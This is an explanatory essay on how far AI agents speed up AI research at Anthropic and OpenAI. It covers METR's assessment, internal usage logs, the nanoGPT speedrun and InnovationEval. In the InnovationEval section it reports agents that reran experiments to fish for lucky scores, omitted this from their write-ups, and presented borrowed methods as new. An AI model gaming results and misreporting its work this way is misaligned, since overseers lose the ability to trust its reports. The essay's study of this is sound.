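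Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis as just one check. People may write more code simply because AI has made coding more fun.

Even when AI does useful work, estimates of the time it saved can overstate the gain. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so it was probably worth far less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

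Kwa's central estimate is 2.5x from coding agents alone, and AI help with other work would raise it. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Only Claude checked the mathematics.

With Greenblatt's weights, a labour uplift of 2.5x speeds up research by about 1.65x and makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, which would be consistent with Anthropic's statement that the speed-up was well short of a doubling. Kwa warns that a larger acceleration could go unnoticed under a threshold of this kind, because it excludes growth in compute. If Anthropic's compute grew eightfold in two years while labour uplift reached 3.5x, the combined input to research would be about 5.1 times as large, but only a factor of two would come from AI help.

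### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic also analysed records of Claude's work and found that Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026 on the most open-ended tasks staff gave it, up 50 percentage points in six months. These figures measure results, but another copy of Claude judged whether each session had succeeded, and staff may have changed the tasks they gave it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised, which is close to a 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale.

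The index weights tasks by how long they take people, so it measures the share of work that AI has taken over. If those tasks no longer took people any time and AI helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35x. AI's help with other tasks would raise that figure, while the time people spend supervising AI would lower it. The index also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

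Anthropic used session records to test models' research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, gave models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time and Opus 4.5's 51% of the time.

The researchers' choices in these cases had obvious room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Following the models' advice would therefore correct some mistakes but replace many good decisions with worse ones, and a researcher can't know in advance which it will do.

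Faster coding has already moved the bottleneck elsewhere. Anthropic says people now struggle to review all the code Claude writes, and that staff have far more new ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

### OpenAI's agent logs

*Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, is OpenAI's first detailed account of how its own researchers use AI. OpenAI defines a researcher as anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its computing systems. By mid-August, their agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running hours were lower than the total hours people worked.

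OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI give its main figures.

| Measure | What it counts | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runtime per researcher, in workdays per day | Effort | 3.1 (August) | 5.7 |
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | Effort | over $600 (August) | $2,400 |
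| Daily agent use at the 90th percentile | Effort | over $7,000 (August) | $23,000 |
| Tasks of 2 to 4 human hours completed without help | Results | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Tasks of 4 to 8 human hours completed without help | Results | 13% (March) | 35% |

The measures of effort grew fastest. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, the median user in the research department generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. But an agent that is slow or keeps failing also runs longer and uses more tokens, and spending can rise simply because people switch to more expensive models. From August to October, the median value of agent use rose about fourfold, while average runtime less than doubled.

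Measures of activity are a little closer to measuring research progress. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot since then, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from AI help. In November OpenAI classed lines of code and experiments as "outputs", but a company can run more experiments without discovering more.

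In August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model as a security measure. Within a week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, which is consistent with the view that compute was holding them back, though the report doesn't establish how valuable the replacement work was.

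There is also some evidence that agents have reduced the time researchers spend waiting for colleagues' help. Researchers at OpenAI post fewer requests for technical help than they used to. Several teams that held sessions to help people fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one has stopped its sessions to work on other improvements to the company's systems.

### Results on delegated tasks

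OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. In the September report, which covered tasks with a known outcome, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at 4 to 8 hours. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

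The success rates in the November report count only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. Between March and October, the rates roughly doubled for the shorter tasks and rose even faster for the longer ones. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Better models and better choices of task could both have raised the rates.

At a 46% success rate, delegating tasks might speed up a researcher's work on them by only about 1.4x. Suppose a researcher delegates ten tasks that would each take three hours. Checking all ten for half an hour each takes five hours, and redoing the 5.4 that fail on average, without help, takes about 16. The work falls from 30 hours to about 21. The true saving could be larger if failed attempts need only small corrections, or smaller if mistakes are hard to spot.

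Agents' success also varies a lot by kind of work. From August to mid-October, they completed 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. In the September data, very little of what researchers' agents produced was high-level planning. In November's interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop", careless work that someone else has to sort out.

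### What researchers would give up to keep their agents

OpenAI's November report also includes a survey that comes closer to measuring value. In it, 101 people said what they would hypothetically give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute.

If 60% of a team with agents does as well as the whole team without them, agents make each remaining person worth about 1.67 people. The labour uplift in Greenblatt's sense would be lower, because adding colleagues helps less than making the existing ones faster. Both figures are far below 4x, even though the survey covers newer models than Anthropic's poll did. But people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues, even hypothetically, which would make the agents look less valuable than they are.

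The two answers can also be used to estimate the weights of labour and compute in the Cobb-Douglas function. Losing 40% of staff hurts as much as losing 30% of compute if labour has a weight of 0.41 and compute 0.59. This compute weight is at the bottom of the range that Ho and Whitfill inferred from company spending. With these weights, the agents' value corresponds to a research speed-up of about 1.23x. Making research four times as fast on the same chips would take about 29 times the labour, compared with 12 times under Greenblatt's weights.

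## Can AI systems discover better training methods on their own?

In the companies' surveys and logs, people decided what to research and AI agents did part of the work. To improve training methods on its own, an agent would have to tune a training program to improve a score, turn known ideas into working code, and find new ideas worth testing in larger models. By late 2026, agents are good at tuning and can implement many known ideas. In the main public tests, no agent has yet invented a training method as good as those in strong human papers.

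### Searching for a better score

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, works on problems where a program can score each attempt. A language model proposes changes to some code, the program scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication in Google's Gemini models. The kernel, a small program that carries out this operation on the chip, became 23% faster, and training Gemini took 1% less time. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time.

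AlphaEvolve also made a FlashAttention kernel up to 32.5% faster. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule jobs that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average. Like FlashAttention, these improvements save time without reducing the amount of arithmetic, but they matter to a company that can't get more chips.

Some of Google's customers have seen much larger gains. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. The chemistry software company Schrödinger sped up both training and running models that predict the forces between atoms by about 4x. Google sells AlphaEvolve to businesses and chose these examples, and it doesn't describe the customers' original code. Gemini's 1% came from a single kernel, in a program that many engineers had already worked on,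 so the customers probably had more left to improve.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy applied a similar search to language model training. In his program, autoresearch, an agent edits the code that trains a small model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. The agent runs roughly 12 experiments an hour on one chip, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements.

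The agent's 20 successful changes, out of 700 attempts, also worked in a larger model, with 24 layers instead of 12. Without that result, the 20 successes would mean little, because luck alone can make about 16 of 700 useless ideas look two standard errors better than the baseline. Together, the changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or 11%. Karpathy had already tuned this program by hand, so the agent found savings that an expert had missed.

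Agents can use the same approach to improve a model's behaviour. TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) describes an Anthropic paper in which automated researchers reliably improved a model's scores on tests for specific kinds of misbehaviour.

### Borrowed ideas in the speedrun

In one track of the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants can change only the optimiser and related settings, and the winner reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect describes having OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 work on this track for two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

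Both agents could read other contestants' public code and took important parts of their best entries from it. When Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing, and Opus 4.7 sometimes stopped for hours to wait for instructions.

In August 2026 Prime Intellect repeated the test with 18 models and no internet access. The agents started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record had by then fallen to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists each model's best run.

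| Model | Steps needed after 24 hours of work | Fewest steps by the end | Share of gap to human record closed | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 811 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 292 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 427 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 963 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 185 |

In May, with access to other people's code, GPT-5.5 had got down to 2,950 steps. Its August run lasted only about a day, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that it relied heavily on human ideas in May.

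Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* concludes that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Nearly all the models found the same winning ideas, but the best ones handled their experiments better, repeating borderline tests, returning to rejected ideas after other parts of the program had changed, and removing components that no longer helped. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Weaker models often gave up on an idea after one bad run. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful kind of normalisation because of bugs in its own code.

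Opus 5 got further than GPT-5.6 Sol with less than a third as many experiments, which is some evidence that better research judgement can make up for a shortage of compute. But results vary a lot by chance. Two runs of the same model typically ended up about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, and Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising.

Fable 5's result amounts to a 1.21x saving in steps. The saving in compute could be smaller, because this track has no time limit and some optimisers use more compute per step. Prime Intellect is also not strongly convinced that methods from the speedrun would work in large models.

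### InnovationEval

Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether an agent can find a new idea and carry out all the research needed to make it work. Owen and Bye (2026) describe the first results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They took a recent paper that the models had not seen, asked the agents to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing baseline, and compared the agents' gains with the paper's. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, which cost thousands of dollars.

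The paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model attempts a task and then re-evaluates its attempt with feedback, such as an error message. Training then moves the model's original predictions towards those it makes with the feedback.

Neither agent came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but Sol apparently copied older methods it already knew, and its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the parts of the method that the rules allowed, that share fell to 15%. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

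Both agents nevertheless reported progress. When their ideas failed, they reran almost identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out. Both also described their methods in detail as if they were new, although the methods had little effect or came from earlier work.

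If people have to check every result this carefully, having AI do the research saves them much less time. Stricter rules can help. Prime Intellect had seen agents exploit repeated tests in earlier runs. In August, it therefore accepted a record only if eight runs, using random seeds the agents couldn't change, beat the target on average by a set margin. A recipe has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing this test by luck. An AI monitor found no cheating in hundreds of reports. But each claim then takes eight training runs instead of one.

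Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and although they probably had the SDPO paper in their training data, they still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method based on a partial version of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 could not match the paper's score even when given its text. The agents therefore had difficulty not only coming up with the idea but also making it work as well as its inventors had.

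InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, so the results may reflect SDPO more than AI research in general. It also has no human control group. SDPO was selected after it had succeeded, and most human researchers given the same baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours would probably not have matched it either. The test is also hard to repeat, because each new generation of models is likely to have been trained on the papers used to test the last one.

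Other tests of open-ended research have given similar results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes experiments in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors graded the work. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. In November 2026, five models also missed the target on 25 machine learning problems that required agents to design their own experiments, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*.

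Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but they also call progress "exceptionally fast" and think models from a year earlier would have done far worse. The speedrun results support their view that progress is fast. After 24 hours, GPT-5.5 had closed 8% of the gap to the human record, compared with 19% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 4.8 had closed 16%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.

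### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which makes it hard to argue that they can't have original ideas. But in mathematics a computer can check a formal proof definitively. A system can therefore make thousands of failed attempts and waste only computing time, and its false claims do little harm because the checker rejects them.

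Testing a new training method requires noisy and expensive training runs, because no checker can verify it the way a proof checker verifies a proof. A result from a model with 124 million parameters also doesn't establish what will happen in one a thousand times larger, whereas a proof covers every case in its theorem.

Failure is also less informative in AI training than in mathematics. Terence Tao, a mathematician quoted by Google DeepMind, values AlphaEvolve partly because it can quickly search for counterexamples to a proposed inequality, and a single counterexample disproves the inequality. A bad training run may result from bugs rather than a flawed training method, as Grok 4.5 illustrates.

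Kernel design is the part of AI research most like mathematics. A new kernel must give the same output as the old one, and a computer can quickly check this and measure the kernel's speed. AI systems' success in mathematics should therefore carry over best to kernel design, and AlphaEvolve's results are consistent with this.

The difficulty of getting feedback may not be the whole explanation. The speedrun gives quick feedback and a clear score, but the agents still found nothing fundamentally new. Prime Intellect can't tell whether this reflects the contest's narrow rules or a limit of the models.

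### Fourfold gains found by AI alone

AI systems can already find a fourfold gain on their own, at least in the literal sense. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small language model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a 3x speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached 52x by April 2026, according to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

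But if a person can quadruple a program's speed in a day, the program was far from optimised. As Prime Intellect points out, the test also runs on CPUs rather than the chips that companies use for large models. The rise from 3x to 52x shows how quickly agents are improving at this kind of work, but it doesn't measure how much they could speed up a leading company's training.

The gains were much smaller where people had already tuned the training program. Reaching 4x would take about 12 gains the size of autoresearch's (1.12x), or more than seven the size of Fable 5's (1.21x), even if each gain fully multiplied the others. Faster kernels alone would not be enough either. A company that already uses 40% of its chips' capacity could do the same calculations at most 2.5 times as fast with perfect kernels.

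Most public tests are also tiny compared with real training runs. PostTrainBench, by Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), gives agents 10 hours on one H100 to improve a small model. OpenRSI, a research community building larger tests, plans one that uses 18,432 H100-hours per run, as much chip time as about 220,000 of autoresearch's five-minute experiments. Its models would have 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters, which is still small by commercial standards.

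Published results can overstate or understate what AI systems can do. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI contributions favour successes, so typical results are probably worse than the published examples. But companies have good reason to keep their most valuable methods secret, and they can give agents far more compute than any of the public tests did.

AI alone would most plausibly reach 4x in a well-tuned training program by accumulating many small improvements, which suits what agents already do well. This would require enough chips to confirm that the improvements work together at full scale. The public tests give little reason to expect 4x from a single AI-invented method, but they cover only models released by about October 2026, and each new generation has done markedly better than the last.

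## Has AI already sped up progress at the leading companies?

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the most direct attempt to measure whether a whole company is developing better models faster, which tests of AI agents on single tasks can't show. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. But Anthropic kept most of the supporting evidence secret, and critics think a new way of training models or more compute for experiments could explain much of the speed-up.

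### What METR saw and what Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusually deep access to an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time employees at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It did not try the unreleased models, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that it didn't ask to.

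METR controlled the conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The estimates would have been especially useful for judging whether fourfold efficiency gains are plausible. The public figures mostly show how capable Anthropic's models are, not how much compute the company needs to reach a given capability.

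METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check.

### How benchmark scores give an acceleration of 1.9x

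The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic includes some of its own benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

To measure acceleration, METR plots the scores against time and compares the slope of the trend on either side of October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before

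METR could place an unreleased model on the timeline by the day most employees got access to it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's main analysis found that Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), making about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

The interval allows for errors in each model's score, but Brinsa points out that it doesn't cover the choice of models. It also doesn't cover assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks. When METR varied those assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

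Task difficulty matters because capability has no natural unit. Suppose a company's best models score 140, 150 and 170 in three successive years. The rate of progress appears to have doubled, from 10 points a year to 20. But the distance between 150 and 170 depends on how far apart the researchers place the hardest tasks. If those tasks are only half as far apart as the researchers assumed, the last model should score 160, and progress has not accelerated.

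The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would be a reason to prefer the estimate based on Anthropic's models alone. METR also warns that progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, and that the company's models now get nearly everything right on more and more of the benchmarks.

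METR's overall conclusion of "about twice as fast" also relies on the redacted evidence, and it applies only to well-specified tasks. The team was not unanimous, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x. A modest acceleration is therefore well supported, but the public data alone can't establish a doubling.

### A lasting change or a single jump?

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview included an earlier version of this trend. If the trend changed at Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic's models gained 15.5 points a year before the change and 28.8 after it, a 1.9x acceleration. If it changed at Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, the rates were 15.7 and 67.4, a 4.3x acceleration. The 4.3x figure depended almost entirely on one model, Mythos Preview.

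At the time, Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the advances behind Mythos Preview to its human researchers. Opus 4.7, which it announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, so it was reasonable to suspect that Mythos Preview was a one-off, perhaps because it was an unusually large model.

The later models make a one-time jump less likely. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate, but that this pattern no longer fits once the unreleased models are included. Adding them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9x.

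Well-informed observers had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team's expectations are therefore unlikely to have biased its estimate upwards.

### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, but that AI caused most of the increase by October 2026. If progress is now twice as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress 1.8 times as fast. The 80% is a subjective guess.

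Anthropic's employees disagreed about how much AI had contributed. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

AI still mostly assists people. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers saw "signs of life". This fits the public tests, in which agents were good at tuning and programming but did not invent strong new methods.

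METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how closely it looked at them.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

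The calculation measures overall progress by effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, this progress is the sum of growth in training compute and gains from better methods. Suppose that better methods used to provide a share s of that progress, and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate. For overall progress to double, methods must improve

k = 1 + 1/s

times as fast as before. If methods provided two-thirds of past progress, as Greenblatt assumes, k is 2.5. If they provided half, k is 3. Cotra gives the same range, but widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

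At the 3.5x a year that Whitfill and colleagues estimated for recent algorithmic progress, efficiency rises fourfold in 13 months. If methods now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a fourfold gain would take four to five months. Both figures use the plainest sense of "4x", which includes gains that depend on larger training runs.

To convert the speed-up in methods into a labour uplift, Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas model with equal weights for labour and compute. In this model, the labour uplift has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, so a speed-up of 2x to 3x requires a labour uplift of 4x to 9x.

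Other assumptions from the debate over compute bottlenecks give different requirements.

| How labour and compute combine | Uplift needed for methods to improve 2x as fast | 2.5x as fast | 3x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb-Douglas, Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55 | 3.5x | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights (Cotra) | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |
| Cobb-Douglas, labour weight of 0.41 from OpenAI's staff survey | 5.4x | 9.3x | 15x |
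| Equal weights, elasticity of 0.71 | 5.2x | 11x | 22x |

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about its old rate. AI therefore has to provide an increasing uplift just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift needed after several months is about 10x, though it could be substantially more or less.

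The requirement could reach that level if, for example, maintaining the old pace took a doubling of combined research input every year. Three months at 2.5 times the old pace bring as much progress as 7.5 months used to, so the next improvements take 1.54 times as much input as before. Ordinary growth in staff and chips over those three months provides only 1.19 times as much. If AI labour alone has to make up the difference, the uplift needed rises from 6.3x to 10.5x. After six months it is almost 18x, so the result depends heavily on when the AI-driven acceleration began.

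### Do researchers really work ten times as fast?

A 10x labour uplift would mean researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

Anthropic's staff reported a similar number in October 2026, estimating on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly close, but the evidence is weak. Brinsa explains that the answers come from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji, and that METR treated them as very loose evidence. Because the polls asked about people's own work, the answers may also leave out time that AI doesn't save, such as waiting for colleagues or experiments.

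Other evidence suggests a lower uplift. In Anthropic's early 2026 survey of 16 employees, the average estimate of the uplift from Opus 4.6 was about 2.5x. In METR's randomised pilot with a fixed research task, people using Fable 5 worked about 1.8 times as fast as people using Opus 4.6. Multiplying the two gives an uplift of about 4.5x for Fable 5. This is a rough check, because the pilot covered only one task and Anthropic had stronger internal models by October. The 4.5x figure is within Cotra's initial range of 4x to 9x, and less than half of what the October polls suggest.

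A 10x uplift is harder to reconcile with the survey of OpenAI's staff, which implied that agents make each person worth about 1.67 people. OpenAI may get less out of its agents than Anthropic does, and the survey question was hypothetical, but neither seems enough to explain such a large gap.

Anthropic, however, estimated in April that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of roughly 40x. If that is right, even a true 12x uplift would not be enough to double progress, so either METR's estimate of the acceleration is too high or something besides faster researchers contributed to it.

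### If compute for experiments grew as well

One possible explanation for Anthropic's acceleration is faster growth in R&D compute, which Cotra's calculation assumes kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that Anthropic had a strong incentive to increase this compute in proportion to AI's uplift, and that if it did, AI's share of the acceleration would be below 50%.

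Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's Cobb-Douglas weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. When AI helps researchers test more ideas, every extra chip becomes more valuable. In this model, that value returns to its old level only once compute has grown by the same factor as labour. A company that could buy enough chips would therefore increase both by the same factor.

This changes Cotra's estimate considerably. For methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, the uplift must be 5.3x if only labour increases, but only 2.5x if R&D compute rises by the same factor as labour. The lower figure matches the uplift Kwa inferred from Anthropic's code output. Growth in R&D compute could therefore explain how progress doubled without researchers becoming ten times as fast.

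It would also reduce the share of the acceleration attributed to AI. With these weights, labour would account for 55% of the faster improvement in methods and compute for 45%, measured on a logarithmic scale. METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI, and multiplying that by 55% gives 44%.

But R&D compute would have to grow faster than it did before October 2025. It was already growing rapidly then, which contributed to the old pace of progress, so continued growth at the same rate can't explain an acceleration. In the example, Anthropic would need 2.5 times as much R&D compute as it would have had on its old trend.

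Anthropic could probably have afforded more chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts its revenue growth at about 10x a year, compared with 3x to 4x for OpenAI. However, Todd describes 10x as Anthropic's longer-term trend, so that growth rate doesn't show that its spending on experiments sped up in late 2025. Chips also take time to obtain, even for a company with plenty of money.

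METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the question, because a company can expand its experiments without growing its final training runs any faster. Anthropic could also have moved chips from safety research to work on capabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between the two, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

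Part of the disagreement is about what it means for AI to cause an acceleration. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is indirectly responsible for the whole acceleration, and METR's 80% could be correct in that sense. But a company that couldn't get more chips would benefit only from faster labour. With a labour uplift of 2.5x and no extra R&D compute, its methods would improve 1.65 times as fast instead of 2.5 times. Tadepalli therefore sees the argument as a reason to favour regulations that restrict R&D compute.

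### OpenAI's trend changed a year earlier

Another explanation is that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, a training method that had already sped up OpenAI's progress. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed this in response to METR's assessment, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*.

The argument relies on Epoch AI's public index. In mid-to-late 2024, the scores of the best models began to rise about twice as fast as before. When nostalgebraist separated the companies, the change appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup, also about twofold, in late 2025, even when its internal models are excluded.

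According to nostalgebraist, the rate of improvement has doubled only once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in 2025, as one would expect if both had adopted the same method at different times. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration by helping with research. If they caused Anthropic's in 2025, one might expect them to have sped up OpenAI again, and the best models would now be improving about four times as fast as they were originally.

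Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from April 2026, supports part of this account. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. Three of the measures showed an acceleration, and the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

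The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Its scores didn't accelerate, perhaps because developers had not trained their models for those conditions. However, the index had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. A new training method can evidently double the pace of progress on the tasks it suits without AI systems helping with the research.

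METR accepts that factors besides AI probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025. It disagrees about what keeps progress fast now, but its reasons are redacted. That progress has stayed fast doesn't show whether AI is the cause, because OpenAI's progress also stayed fast after 2024, before agents could do much research.

But the public scores give only a limited view of OpenAI. nostalgebraist admits that the data are sparse and noisy. The data also leave out unreleased models, which strengthened the evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. OpenAI's progress may also have changed more recently. Cotra and Denain calculated that its pre-training loss fell about seven times faster in 2026 than in the years before, and reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't affect that loss. Benchmark scores for OpenAI's internal models would be a better test of whether its progress has sped up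 a second time.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

The size and cause of the acceleration also matter for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to Cotra, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting this threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

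In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, a private version that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

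METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

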